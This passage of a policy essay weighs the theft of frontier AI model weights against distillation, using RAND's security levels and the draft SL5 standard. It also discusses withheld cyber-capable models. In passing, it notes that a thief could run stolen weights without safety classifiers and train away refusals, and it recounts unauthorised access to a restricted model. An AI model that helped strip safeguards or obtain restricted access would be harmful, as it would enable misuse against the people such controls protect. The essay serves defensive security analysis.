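The lag is evidence against McGuire's claim, taken literally. A company that had stolen Claude's weights in February would immediately have had a model as good as Claude, yet Chinese models were still six or seven months behind in November. But McGuire said "in effect", and he was arguing for punishing distillers by barring them from American cloud services or tightening chip controls. For that purpose, it is enough that distillers get much of the value of American research without paying for it.

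So McGuire is describing what the victim loses, and Toner what the taker ends up with. The added value of theft depends on what the taker ends up with, and Toner is right about that. She doesn't say how big the difference is, though, and she concedes that public information doesn't show how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Any figure for $V$ therefore rests on an estimate of that help.

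Sokhansanj also rejects the word "theft", because the model remains a black box to the distiller. He says there is no evidence that distillers obtain a model's full private reasoning or its token probabilities. He may be too confident about the reasoning, because OpenAI's testers could often recover it until the company improved its safeguards. Interconnects also reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting this reasoning. Token probabilities separate distillation from weight theft more clearly, since someone who stole the weights could read all of them.

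### Three kinds of state

China is the usual example of a rival, but few other states have several developers near the frontier. The table compares China with two other kinds of state. The entries are inferences from the evidence about distillation, and nobody has measured them.

| State | Best model it could have by distilling | What it could have from stolen weights | What theft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
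| Near-frontier developers and much compute | Its own base model, improved by distillation and RL, about 6 to 7 months behind | The frontier model, which it can run at scale and develop further | Some months of lag, removed once, and abilities it could not query |
| Much compute but no strong developer | A downloaded model with modest improvements, 6 to 7 months behind or more; years behind if it has to use its own base | The frontier model at scale, once its engineers get it working | The most of the three if good open-weight models are unavailable, otherwise much less |
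| Little compute | A small downloaded model that is good at a few tasks | The frontier model, for a small number of tasks | A lot for a few sensitive uses, little for the economy or for research |

If distillation needs a strong student model, a state with data centres but no strong AI developer gains little from it. Stealing a frontier model's weights would give that state the base model, the RL training and the teacher's abilities. If the state would still be two years behind the frontier after distilling into its own base model, stolen weights would add 30 points.

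Open-weight models shrink this advantage because the state can download a strong student. If the best open model is seven months behind, theft adds about 9 points instead of 30. The benefit also ends sooner, because the next good open model may match the stolen one within months. Over the whole period, the state would gain about a twelfth as much from theft as it would if it had no open-weight models to download.

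How much a rival state could gain from theft depends on whether companies in other countries keep releasing their models for free download. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Each extra month that the best downloadable model lags behind the frontier adds 1.25 points to the state's potential gain from theft.

A stolen model is also harder to use than a downloaded one, because open-weight models usually come with instructions and software for running them. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief needs the weights, the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and computing power to run the model. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. DeepSeek's engineers could probably do that, but a state that has never built a large model might struggle, or take so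 long that much of the benefit would be gone.

### What a state with few chips could do

A state with little compute could run a stolen model, but not many copies of it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so this estimate uses Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes, in line with Toner's estimate of several terabytes for leading models. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy would fit on about 20 chips, or three ordinary servers, which almost any government could afford.

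Running a stolen model at scale is expensive. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run. At half a cent, $10 million would buy 2 trillion tokens, which is plenty for a hacking unit. But 100,000 copies running nonstop at 50 tokens a second would write about 160 trillion tokens a year and cost almost $800 million. The price is old, and it assumes a well-run data centre that is busy most of the time. Still, it suggests that a poor state could use a stolen model to look for weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, but not to automate its own research.

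A rival state has little reason to steal a model's weights for ordinary work, because it can pay for access to the same model and the company selling that access supplies the chips. Theft mainly lets the state use the model for work the company would refuse to do or might report. With the weights, the state can also use logit distillation to make a small model that is cheap to run.

The state could also rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model and fly home with it. A thief could carry a stolen model the same way, since it would fit on a few drives. But the state would then be running the model on someone else's machines, and the owner might notice or come under pressure from the United States.

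### What China would gain

For a state like China, stealing the weights would remove the lag and also provide abilities that distilled copies miss, especially outside the tasks the distiller asked about. The weights contain everything the model can do, including things the thief hasn't thought to ask for.

The weights would also help the thief distill better, because it could use methods that need the teacher's probabilities. It could also use the stolen model to grade attempts during RL, and no one could cut off its access by closing an account.

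A thief would have to do all this on its own chips, whereas a distiller gets the teacher's answers from American ones. Anthropic counted 190 million exchanges in its September report. Producing that much text at the rate at which DeepSeek generated the samples for R1's students would take between 2.3 million and 5.8 million chip-hours, roughly one to two times what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A frontier model is probably larger than R1 and would need more. China could spare that much computing time, but it would be a real burden for a company already short of chips.

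### Models nobody can query

Theft adds the most when a rival can't query a model and so can't distill it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. It argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Stealing the weights would have given China much the same opportunity, although American companies would also have had the model and could have been repairing their software.

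scaling01 expected Chinese models to need about eleven months to reach Mythos Preview's level. If so, stealing the model in April would have been worth about 14 points at first. Over the whole period, it would have been worth nearly three times as much as stealing a model that Chinese models would take 6.5 months to match.

A company can also sell a model while withholding some of its abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers, so at least part of the restriction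 lies outside the model. A thief would run the model without them, and could probably also train it to stop refusing requests, as people have done with open-weight models.

In neither example does a thief keep an advantage for long. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes Mythos as the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a well-known test of hacking skills. But it reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network the AI Security Institute built, and had the highest success rate for the number of tokens it used. When one company withholds a model, a competitor may soon sell one nearly as good, though the competitor may also restrict its model's cyber abilities.

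Outsiders sometimes gain access to a withheld model without stealing its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which a group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group apparently used the model but did not get its weights. With enough time, a distiller with that kind of access could collect answers from a withheld model.

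### Why one theft doesn't bring the lead

A thief that steals the weights of the best existing model has, at that moment, a model as good as the makers' own. But the makers still have their staff, their chips and their next model, which may already be in training. Toner distinguishes a model from the algorithms, data and hardware used to build it, and stealing the weights provides none of those three.

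Algorithms are the hardest of them to steal all at once. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company's know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, though a short conversation may be enough to give away one idea. Toner lists cases of theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. A rival that combined thefts like these with stolen weights would keep up for longer than one with the weights alone.

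How long parity lasts depends on what the thief can do by itself. Suppose that it builds on the stolen model and gains $r$ points a month from its own work, while the leaders gain $g$. If $r$ is smaller than $g$, the gap opens again and reaches its old size after

$$\frac{gL}{g - r}$$

months. For a lag of 6.5 months, that is 13 months if the thief progresses at half the leaders' pace and 26 months at three quarters. This is longer than in the simplest case, where the thief only ran the stolen model. To take the lead, though, the thief needs $r$ to be larger than $g$, the same condition that a distiller faces once it has drawn level.

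A thief with more compute than the leaders could meet that condition, but China couldn't in 2026 because it had far less. A state could also lead in a narrower area without leading in capability, for example by putting new models to military use faster.

Stealing a model that speeds up AI research could also change the outcome. But the leaders would have the same model and more chips to run it on, so the thief would get ahead only if it gained more from the model than they did. That might happen if the leaders restricted their own use of the model because they thought it unsafe, while the thief used it freely.

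*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a theft of this kind. As a scenario, it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. China's leaders believe their spies can probably steal an American company's weights only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They risk being shut out by waiting for a better model than the current one, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that the company uses for its own research. Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's progress on algorithms.

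In the scenario, China has far less compute than the United States, and even with the stolen weights it is still about two months behind in the autumn. But this small gap makes the Americans reluctant to slow down when they begin to suspect that their newest model is dangerous. So a theft could matter a great deal even if the thief never takes the lead.

A distiller can start again with each new release, as MiniMax did, but a thief may get only one chance. The thief therefore has good reason to save that chance for a model it can't query, which makes withheld models more likely targets than public ones.

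### Is strict weight security pointless while a model is on sale?

American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and CNAS points out that distillation bypasses these defences because it doesn't need the weights. CNAS concludes that the United States should stop distillation, but someone could also conclude that strict weight security is a waste of money while a company sells access to the same model.

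Most discussions of weight security use the five security levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, each defined by the attackers it should withstand. Sella Nevo and others interviewed 32 experts for the report and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets |
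| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most of the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

RAND's list of 38 kinds of attack includes distillation, alongside stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. That seems to support the sceptic, since a company that sells its model remains open to distillation however well it protects against the other 37.

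But the argument works only if every method gives the attacker an equally good copy equally soon. Distillation produces a later and less complete copy than theft does, so preventing theft still puts the attacker at a disadvantage. RAND does think protection becomes pointless once a company has published a model's weights, but selling the model's answers gives away less than publishing its weights.

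The measures that protect weights also do little against distillation. For SL3, RAND recommends limiting how many requests anyone can make with the same credentials. The three companies in Anthropic's February complaint used about 24,000 accounts for their 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped many ordinary customers. A company therefore needs separate defences against weight theft and distillation.

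### What the highest level is for

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, its top security level. The current successor to that level is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026). They work with a task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. Their standard addresses an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

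Their main use case is a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. Under the draft, the model would stay on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in special enclosures within that network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues also include the model's outputs in what must be protected, because a rival could use them for distillation. At this level the sceptic's premise fails, since the company isn't selling the model to the public.

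The limit on outgoing data would be hard to combine with a large public service. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need about five weeks to get a three-terabyte file out. But a service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text daily, so a limit that low would block most of its answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Such limits are much easier to justify for a model that only its makers use.

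Today's companies are a long way from SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which isn't meant to stop states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that they won't reach SL5 alone, because each further layer of protection costs much more while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. It recommends that the government share the cost and provide secure sites. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme for the same purpose. The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 companies will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

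Because this takes years, a company that starts now will be protecting the models it has in 2028 or later, so it should weigh the cost against the value of those models, not today's. It may not want to sell the best of them.

### When the sceptic is right

The case against strict weight security is strongest when all of these conditions hold:

- The likely thief already has strong developers who can distil the model quickly and well.
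- The company sells its best model and holds back none of its important abilities.
- It replaces the model so often that a stolen one soon loses its value.
- The thief wants the model for ordinary uses, which the company's safeguards and monitoring wouldn't prevent.

A Chinese company that wants a better coding assistant may meet all four. Stealing the weights of a public Claude model would save it some months, but it could reach much the same capability by distilling. SL5 would probably cost more than it was worth if that were the only threat.

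The argument fails if any of its conditions fails. A criminal gang has no strong developers and wants the model for the things that safeguards prevent, so even a company that sells all its models needs SL3. A state with many chips and no developers would gain a lot from theft if it couldn't download a good model. The second condition fails for Mythos Preview, for Astra's restricted abilities, and for any new model in the weeks or months before its release. The third fails for a model that can do AI research, because even a short period of use could help the thief build the next model.

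A state that wants to keep up can also partly substitute theft for distillation. If the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in the autumn of 2026 work, and China's lag grows from 6.5 months towards 13, China's total gain from stealing a model could rise up to fourfold. Toner warned the Senate against diverting resources from other threats to fight distillation. Her warning would matter more if the measures worked, because the weights would then be worth more to a thief.
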